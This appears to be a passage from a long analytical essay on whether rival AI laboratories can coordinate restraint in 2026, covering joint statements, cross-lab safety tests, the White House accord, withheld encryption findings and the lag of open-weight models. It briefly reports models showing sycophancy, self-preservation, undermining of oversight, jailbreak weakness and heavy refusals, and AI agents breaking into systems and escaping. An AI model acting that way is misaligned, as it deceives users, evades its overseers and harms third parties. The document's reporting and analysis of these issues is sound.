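Rivals matched one case in ten, the secrecy over GPT-4, which was good for business. A looser rule that counted any overlap would add OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in August. The list is incomplete because a laboratory may hold something back without saying so. Undisclosed restraint might still prevent harm, but it cannot persuade a rival to do the same.

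## What rival laboratories have done together

Laboratories have rarely copied one another's pauses, but they have taken some steps together. Their leaders signed a joint statement, four companies founded an association, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In December 2026 the two companies jointly announced that they were withholding a dangerous discovery.

Few of these steps required anyone to do anything difficult, and it is often hard to tell what caused them. People may act alike because they share a fear or because a government has called them together, even if they don't trust one another. A joint step is therefore evidence that personal ties help laboratories cooperate only if there is some sign that those ties led to it.

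### Before 2026

OpenAI's *Charter*, published in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board and while Amodei still worked there, contains the most generous promise any laboratory has made to its rivals. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

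OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a rival and help it if the rival is close enough to success and careful enough. The rival would owe nothing in return. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has never stopped competing with anyone under this promise. The promise can hardly apply to Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, as long as Altman does not know whether Anthropic's approach is safe.

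On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Sutskever all signed it. They did not promise to do anything. An outside group had collected the names, so the three chief executives did not need to speak to one another, and shared alarm is enough to explain why they signed. The statement did put on record that the heads of three competing laboratories professed the same fear, as the employees' letter did for their staff three years later.

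Government pressure clearly played a part in the founding of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2023. On 21 July those four companies and three others made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later the four announced the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

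Members of the Forum pay for research, compare safety practices and talk to governments. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement meant to help them share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The agreement goes further than the one-sentence statement because it gives rivals a way to warn each other. But no member has to limit what it builds or tell the others what it is training.

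The 2025 exchange of safety tests is the joint step most likely to have grown out of personal ties. In early summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models, such as filters on what users can ask, so that they would not interfere with the tests.

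Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to help with harmful projects, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine human oversight. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. Every model tested from either company, except o3, showed some sycophancy.

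OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They did well at putting the developer's instructions ahead of conflicting requests from users, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but got more answers wrong.

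Both companies published unflattering results about themselves, a small sacrifice for each. Neither had to change or delay a model because of the other's findings, or to repeat the exercise. They tested only released models, so neither learned anything about what the other was building, which a pact to slow down would need to cover.

No government request or accident prompted the tests. Many people at Anthropic had once worked at OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who spoke publicly for the project, had been Amodei's colleague for more than four years. These ties make it plausible that the tests grew out of personal relationships, but they are only circumstantial evidence. At about the same time, however, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Zaremba told TechCrunch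 that this was unrelated to the tests and that he expected competition to remain fierce.

### From the September essay to the December milestones

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Altman and Musk supported it the same day, and Hassabis followed with reservations about the details. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare agreement among the major laboratories on something so critical, but warned that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

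Only Altman attached a promise to his support. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. It did so two months later, on narrower terms than Anthropic's. A chief executive gives up almost nothing by endorsing an essay, and refusing might have made him look like the least careful person in the industry.

There is little sign that private contact produced this agreement. AP noted on 16 September that it came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of the danger to humanity. It also came soon after the summer's break-ins. Altman and Musk had faced each other in court that spring, and Musk had called Anthropic evil in February. Given this hostility, the leaders are more likely to have reacted to the same events than to have settled the matter as friends. They may have spoken privately first, but there is no public evidence that they did.

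Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to AP that people might come to judge success in AI as they do in air travel, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. If customers did that, a laboratory would gain less from racing ahead with an unsafe model, and its leader would not need to trust rivals as much before holding back. In September this was still a hope, as customers had kept buying from companies whose agents had broken into other people's systems.

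Better evidence of direct contact appeared three days after the essay. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were privately discussing a new industry-wide safety body. Such a body could set common standards and checkpoints that developers would have to pass as their models became more powerful. Competitors could then coordinate on safety without any one of them slowing down alone.

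The three companies were at least discussing something more demanding than a shared statement. Two of them had unusually close links, since Google owns part of Anthropic and Hassabis reportedly holds a stake of his own. But Hassabis had publicly proposed a standards body in July, which gave the companies something to discuss whether or not their leaders liked one another. The account does not list Meta or SpaceXAI as participants, and a voluntary body without them would leave two large competitors free to ignore its checkpoints.

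Two weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump described it as morally binding, NDTV Profit reported.

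Every duty in the accord concerns only the signatory's own conduct. A signatory does not have to slow down, share its plans or do anything that depends on the behaviour of the other five. This makes the accord much safer under antitrust law than a joint pause, but much less useful to a leader who wants to know whether rivals are holding back. The government clearly played a role, since Anthropic signed even though it had sued the same administration earlier that year and could barely share a stage with OpenAI, which also signed.

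Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA lists the results as given in a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | How the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for checking that models stay aligned and do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways | The companies "agreed" |
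| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls | The signatories "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | The companies "will aim to" |

The deadlines improve on September, because outsiders will be able to see in the new year whether a company has hired an auditor. The wording is softest on the board committee, which would judge whether the company was keeping its word. CNA's account mentions no requirement for a company to show its auditor's findings to the other signatories, and none of the milestones concerns the industry body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been discussing.

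### Weaknesses in encryption

The White House also used the meeting of 3 December to repeat its assurance that AI companies' discoveries related to the security of encryption posed no immediate and widespread threat. These discoveries are the closest parallel in the history of AI to the physicists' situation in 1939, because researchers at rival laboratories had separately found something dangerous and had to decide how much to tell the world.

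Cryptography scrambles information so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Banks, hospitals, messaging services and armies depend on it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, impossible to solve in a useful length of time. People trust these problems because experts have tried for decades to solve them quickly and failed, but nobody has proved that it can't be done, so a better attack is always possible in principle.

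Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which exploits the physics of very small things, could solve some of these problems. No such computer exists yet, but governments have started to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the American standards.

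The government was already urging haste before the laboratories' findings were public. The White House issued an executive order on the subject on 23 June 2026. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the order warned that foreign powers may be collecting encrypted data now to read once they have machines that can decrypt it.

By late November, there were rumours that AI companies had broken something important. thezvi recounts the events in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were sitting on cryptographic bombshells, and many readers took this to mean more than he had said. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on an Anthropic paper, posted its title in coded form. Somebody had decoded it by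 the next morning.

Anthropic published the paper with three others that evening. They concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. The company's unreleased models had found a method that would, in theory, solve some lattice problems faster on a quantum computer, but only with keys far longer than any in use. At real key lengths the method is much slower than existing ones, and Anthropic said it had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat. The company still called the two standards among the strongest available, but said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice they use. The other papers raised its confidence in a different type.

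More than twenty cryptographers had formed a group that weekend to review the work. They agreed that the method fell far short of breaking the standards. They advised everyone to keep moving to the standards, at the highest security level their systems could support, because the older cryptography is much easier for a quantum computer to break. Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and to the American government before publishing.

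The real alarm came from unpublished findings. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, urged operators of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that a second statement that day, from the NSA and two other federal offices, asked government and industry to upgrade quickly but denied any immediate, widespread threat. Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the second statement, according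 to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

On Saturday 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement, which OpenAI published, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Before the statement, MeriTalk and Infosecurity Magazine had both connected the NSA's urgency with the lattice papers, which was a reasonable guess because those were the only results outsiders could read, but it left out the more important findings.

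The undisclosed findings concern some of the cryptography that governments had already been urging organisations to replace for other reasons, and the remedy is the same. The companies did not name the systems involved or claim that anybody could break them today. They said they had reported the findings promptly to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also planned to finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

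Outsiders cannot check the mathematics, but the NSA had confirmed the companies' claim that there were discoveries. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that a discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate danger. The two governments seem unlikely to have invented a weakness that frightens their own banks.

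### The request to stop looking

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, a German account of the American coverage, adds that the request came before the public warning of 2 December. A small, separate team was to do any further work in close coordination with the agency. OpenAI had reportedly isolated its own research before then. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, and by 4 December neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

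The joint statement a day later did not mention a request. The companies wrote that they test their models' abilities in cryptography to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time, and that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), understood this to mean that the companies were continuing their tests. The statement is consistent with either of two possibilities: they may have declined the request, or they may have accepted the small team and continued testing within it.

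They credited the argument to Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed closer coordination between the laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, and considered responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. But she distinguished careful disclosure from slowing down discovery itself. She argued that cryptography is strong because people have attacked it openly for decades, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. The companies that quoted her also have an interest in continuing their research.

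Her distinction matters more than the authority behind it. Suppose three other laboratories could find the same weaknesses, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any month. The chance that none has succeeded after t months is 0.98³ᵗ. That is about 65 per cent after seven months, when OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have moved their own systems, and about 5 per cent after 49 months.

Forty-nine months would run to the start of 2031, the American and British target for moving to quantum-resistant encryption, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's cyber security centre wants large organisations to finish by 2035. The 2 per cent is invented, and the true chance would probably rise as models improve. But on almost any figures, secrecy is far more likely to protect the two companies until they have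 moved than to protect a hospital until it moves in 2031.

A pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would not change the 2 per cent chance, but publishing the method would raise it close to certainty. This supports both halves of Goldwasser's distinction. It also partly supports the NSA, because a discovery can escape from the laboratory that made it. After the escapes of July and September, OpenAI in particular has good reason to let as few people and models as possible near a new attack. The argument that adversaries will make the same discoveries anyway is a persuasive reason not to stop the research, but a weak objection to doing it in a small team.

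The argument also applies beyond cryptography. If slowing down is pointless because others will make the same discoveries, it is pointless for frontier models too. Yet on 30 November Amodei, in his second essay, and Altman and Brockman, in their own statement, had called for limits on those models. They could reply that the cases differ, because defenders who find a weakness first can replace the system, while a laboratory that is first to build an AI it cannot control has protected nobody. That is a good reply, but the companies did not make it in their statement, and a leader who wants to avoid a slowdown can now quote them.

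### How close the parallel with 1939 is

In both cases, two laboratories reached a dangerous result at nearly the same time. In 1939 Columbia and Paris each wrongly thought they had many competitors, and nobody could correct them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported to the American government, so it knew about both findings. Public accounts do not reveal when either company learned of the other's finding. Szilard's plan also needed the consent of laboratories in four countries, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco and answer to the same authorities.

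The rivalry in 2026 was more personal than the one between Szilard and Joliot, who barely knew each other and disagreed over a practical question. Altman and Amodei had spent the year insulting each other's companies, and AFP remarked that the two rarely issue anything together. Their joint statement shows that two laboratories can withhold the same thing even when their leaders are hostile to each other.

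OpenAI and Anthropic also avoided a quarrel over who was first. They announced both discoveries in one sentence and left out the exact dates, whereas the physicists' plan would have recorded the date of each discovery. The companies gave no reason for leaving out the dates, and a date might help an adversary work out which model or method led to a discovery. But while the dates are secret, neither company can start another argument over credit like the one in September about the Navier–Stokes equations.

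The largest difference is the role of the state. The physicists decided for themselves what to hold back, even under Breit's scheme of 1940. In 2026 the laboratories went to the government promptly, consulted it on what to publish, and reportedly received a request from an intelligence agency to stop. Each company could therefore hold back because of its dealings with Washington, without any promise from the other. People at the two companies must have spoken to draft the joint statement, but nothing public shows that Altman and Amodei talked or that friendships between researchers played a part. The episode is therefore weak evidence for a restraint network.

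The NSA's involvement also makes the motive harder to judge. The agency reads foreign communications, so it might value a weakness that only it and two American companies understand. According to Cornelißen, it has been using AI for months to test encryption standards and keeps the results to itself. The public warning counts against the worst suspicion, that the agency wants to exploit the weakness, because it gives people a chance to replace the vulnerable encryption.

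In 1939 the secret was partly the fact itself, and once that was out, Szilard still wanted to withhold the number of neutrons. OpenAI and Anthropic chose a position something like Szilard's. They announced that a weakness exists and that AI can find it, but kept the method secret. The drawback is that foreign laboratories now know this too, much as physicists in Germany and Britain learned from the French papers where to look.

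But the public could not prepare a defence against an atomic bomb in 1939, whereas organisations can replace weak encryption if someone gives them a reason to hurry. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, brought its own deadline for doing so forward to 2027, and Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from one widely used form of encryption. Such moves can be clues to what the laboratories found, as the silence of American journals was to attentive readers during the war.

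Keeping the fact secret had begun to do damage as well. Between 25 November and 5 December, people filled the gap with made-up stories, including one about a mathematical proof that Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny. The mathematician Elliot Glazer accused Anthropic of causing needless panic by holding back its lattice papers for weeks. thezvi replies that critics saw one harmless result and wrongly assumed nothing else was going on. Glazer has a point about the lattice papers, which were safe to publish and had already partly leaked, but his complaint does not apply to the method that remains secret.

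The cryptographers who reviewed those papers asked laboratories to share more about what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. A report that a system withstood a serious attack helps defenders and reveals little sensitive information. Breit's committee similarly let sensitive papers circulate among researchers who could use them.

The physicists who kept quiet in 1939 and 1940 risked losing credit for a discovery, and the younger ones risked their careers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some prestige and took on the expense of changing their own systems early, but neither lost a product, since an attack on encryption has hardly any lawful customers. A company that published one would have exposed its own data and its clients' along with everybody else's. In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory gains by racing alone. Here, publishing alone would have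 brought blame and lawsuits, so each company did better by keeping quiet whatever the other did, and neither leader had to trust the other.

Holding back a profitable model would be harder than keeping the method secret. Anthropic took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, from customers who can switch to a competitor when its models fall behind, and secrecy put hardly any of that money at risk. A breach of secrecy would also have been easy to see, since somebody would have published the attack, while a company could hide a training run it had promised to delay. The companies did not offer to delay the unreleased models that had found the weaknesses. They said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that none would help anyone develop new attacks, which suggests they still expected to use or sell those models.

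## Developers outside the group

A slowdown agreed among people who know one another lasts only until somebody outside the agreement catches up, just as OpenAI and Anthropic can keep a weakness in encryption secret only until another laboratory finds it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected it. The Chinese laboratories, which publish the strongest models that anyone can download, had no part in it.

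### Meta

Zuckerberg is on the edge of the group. He once exchanged texts with Musk about buying OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, one of Meta's senior researchers, came from OpenAI and signed the employees' letter in July. Zuckerberg still refused, even though Meta's staff have much the same ties to rival laboratories as the others do.

Zuckerberg wrote that each company has the duty and the motive to train its models no faster than is safe, and can do so on its own, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He did accept Amodei's first step, calling independent evaluators "industry best practice" and asking for more of them, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Outsiders might therefore be able to confirm what Meta is doing, even if Meta promises its rivals nothing.

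Profit may not be his only reason. In an essay in August he argued that the power of advanced AI should not rest with a handful of companies, institutions or governments, and a pact among five laboratories would let those five set the pace of the technology. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected on similar grounds and also opposed letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times.

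Zuckerberg's refusal became more important in October. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that Meta had reached the frontier with two new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and that he again rejected coordinated pacing. Much of the evidence comes from Meta itself. The testing firm Artificial Analysis called the models a material jump over earlier Meta models, which is a weaker claim than reaching the frontier, but another firm, Vals, ranked Wonder first on its cybersecurity tests. Meta also planned to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026, twice as much as the year before. Unless these results are badly misleading, the other American laboratories have little or no lead over Meta to give up by slowing down.

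### How far behind the open models are

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Xiaomi have built their following largely on open weights, publishing their models' parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or change them. The gap between these models and the best closed ones roughly limits how long other laboratories could pause without these developers.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the strongest open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test was lenient, since an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of Epoch's statistical resamples.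 When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

Epoch thinks four months may be too short for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

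*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with that of older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and it warns against applying the results to other abilities. The results also don't show whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

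The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested the same model. CAISI (2026) found its hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's and its general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later estimates.

| Measured by | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
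| AISI, summer | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, summer | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Z.ai, however, reported that its GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch distrusts developers' own scores on public benchmarks, so the October estimate deserves more weight. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers also found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, though it beat GLM-5.2.

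### What a lead can buy

If the leading laboratories are four months ahead, and the others improve at the speed the leaders had been keeping, the leaders can fall four months behind their own schedule before anyone overtakes them. They could stop for four months or work at half speed for eight, but only once, because either would end their lead. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead, or a fifth of a seven-month one.

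The developers behind might not keep up that speed. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. The alleged purpose was distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. If half of the followers' progress came from copying the leaders, they would slow to half speed once there was nothing new to copy, and a four-month lead would last eight months. If they instead sped up by half, the lead would last less than three months. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much the followers depend on the leaders.

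A pause would also do nothing about abilities that closed models already have. Open models will probably match those abilities within months even if every closed laboratory stops today, which is why AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Nobody can withdraw a model once other people have copies. After Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Epoch AI found that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

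### How many have to agree

In the two-laboratory example, where racing alone was worth 6, a leader needed to be two-thirds sure that the other would hold back. With four rivals, any one of whom could spoil the result, the leader would need to be about 90 per cent sure of each. More generally, if each of N rivals independently holds back with probability p, then pᴺ must be at least 2/3, so p must be at least (2/3)^(1/N).

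| Other laboratories (N) | Confidence needed in each if racing alone is worth 6 | If it is worth 7 | Chance that all hold back if each is 80% likely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 13% |

Forlini likewise calls a slowdown only as effective as its weakest link. People also keep leaving laboratories to start new ones. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and those of Mistral, the leading French laboratory, came from DeepMind and Meta. The founders of each new company have friends at the old ones, but the company is one more party that might have to agree.

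The formula assumes that the laboratories decide independently, which they may not. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of an event, such as a frightening accident, that would make all five of the others hold back, and that otherwise none of them will. The leader can then be 70 per cent sure that all five will hold back, which is enough. If each were separately 70 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five did so would be only 17 per cent. A shared reason to stop can therefore make it much more likely that all five hold back than a separate friendship with each of their leaders would.

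It also assumes that a single racer makes holding back worthless, which is false if the racer is too far behind to catch up before the pause ends. The number of developers that matter therefore depends on the length of the pause. For six weeks, Anthropic would mainly have to worry about OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and would need to be about 90 per cent sure that each would hold back. Over a year, the open-weight developers could overtake it too. Adding DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Alibaba makes nine others and raises the required confidence in each to 96 per cent. The requirement is less strict if a racer does only partial damage. If holding back while somebody else races is worth 2 instead of 0, the leader needs to be 87 per cent sure of each of five others instead of 92.

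The assumption least likely to hold for outsiders is that everyone prefers joint restraint to racing alone. If every laboratory froze where it was, those behind would stay behind. Suppose joint restraint is worth only 5 to one of them, and racing alone is still worth 6. It will race even if it is sure the others will hold back. Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling on capability in November. A laboratory that is behind should find a ceiling easier to accept than a freeze, because it could keep improving until it reached the ceiling.

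### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials and newspapers objected mainly that the plan would keep China behind. Amodei's September essay urged the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands, and to act against smugglers and Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese government's reaction. The state newspaper China Daily said the plan was meant to blunt China's advance and compared it to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused the American companies of trying to keep their market dominance, and pointed out that they were still adding computing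 power and preparing to sell shares.

The objection about chips rests on Amodei's own words, so a Chinese laboratory has good reason to take it seriously even if it distrusts state media, which would probably have attacked a purely altruistic plan too.

The developers did not slow down either. They released 16 models in one month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by NDTV Profit. An engineer who had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected slowing down because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Kanchwala (2026) reported on 3 December in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Chinese AI experts wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation.

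Z.ai did hold back one release, though. On 14 August it said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai wrote on the model page, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Selected security partners had access during the delay, and Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay was short and only postponed a permanent step, but Z.ai accepted it without a promise of anything in return from a rival. A week before Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI had paused some work on Astra over similar fears, though nothing public connects the two decisions. On 17 August Greg Brockman responded to the release plan with a post warning about open models with hacking skills near the frontier.

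### Contacts across the Pacific

Some Chinese leaders have personal ties to American laboratories. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote influential papers on language models with Zihang Dai, later a founding member of xAI. DeepSeek has recruited mainly from Chinese universities and probably has fewer such ties. There is no public sign that anyone has used these ties to discuss holding back. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, among other companies, of copying its model.

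Senior scientists have a more organised link. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. A similar fear prompted the American employees' letter two years later. These scientists have the standing that Szilard lacked in 1939, but most do not lead AI laboratories and cannot stop a training run.

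At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from inside and outside the group also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. Zhipu, Mistral, Cohere and Meta signed, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not. Each company chose its own thresholds. The outsiders that signed were evidently willing to promise unilateral restraint when governments asked, but no signatory agreed to hold back if another did.

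The official channel is newer. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 26 September that the two governments would begin talks by November, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that they had agreed on a way to report AI incidents to each other. In November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that each side would promptly warn the other of serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from a report of a public speech by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

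Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said that the American limits on chip sales would stay.

Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, as the Los Angeles Times describes:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
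2. testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
4. a full slowdown or pause.

The November talks touch on the second level, though exchanging methods falls well short of agreeing to test. Nothing announced so far limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still help a later agreement, because a government that can ask about an alarming report is less likely to act on a false one. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP that the coordination a slowdown would need was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

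### Whether a small core could go first

Optimists can argue that a few laboratories with a clear lead should act first and persuade the rest later. Those laboratories would spend a few months on safety, publish what they learned, and show that a company can slow down and survive. Some outsiders already accept parts of the plan. Zuckerberg supports evaluators, and China Daily has called for the United States and China to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

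Pessimists can reply that a single outsider could defeat the plan, as the French laboratory did in 1939. Meta is the obvious candidate. If it is as close to the frontier as it claims, it could overtake the others almost as soon as they paused. The optimists' plan therefore depends on Meta agreeing, or on an American law that binds it. With Meta included, the measured gaps suggest that the core could pause for roughly four to seven months. A longer pause would need the Chinese laboratories as well.

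The chip limits that Amodei demands would help a short pause by the core but damage the chances of a long one that includes China. If the limits extended the lead over Chinese developers to more than a year, Anthropic would need to trust only its four American rivals for a year's pause, and the confidence it needed in each would fall from 96 to 90 per cent. But the limits also give Chinese laboratories a reason to treat any later invitation to join a pause as a trap.

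The comparison with 1939 is too gloomy in one respect. Once Joliot had published, nobody could make the result secret again, whereas a laboratory that has paused can start training again if an outsider gets close. It would have lost some of its lead but could avoid losing more. It would also have warning of most Chinese competitors' progress, since anyone can download and test their open-weight models, as AISI and CAISI do. But that warning would come only when a model was released, and rivals can judge the progress of a closed laboratory such as Meta only from what it chooses to sell.
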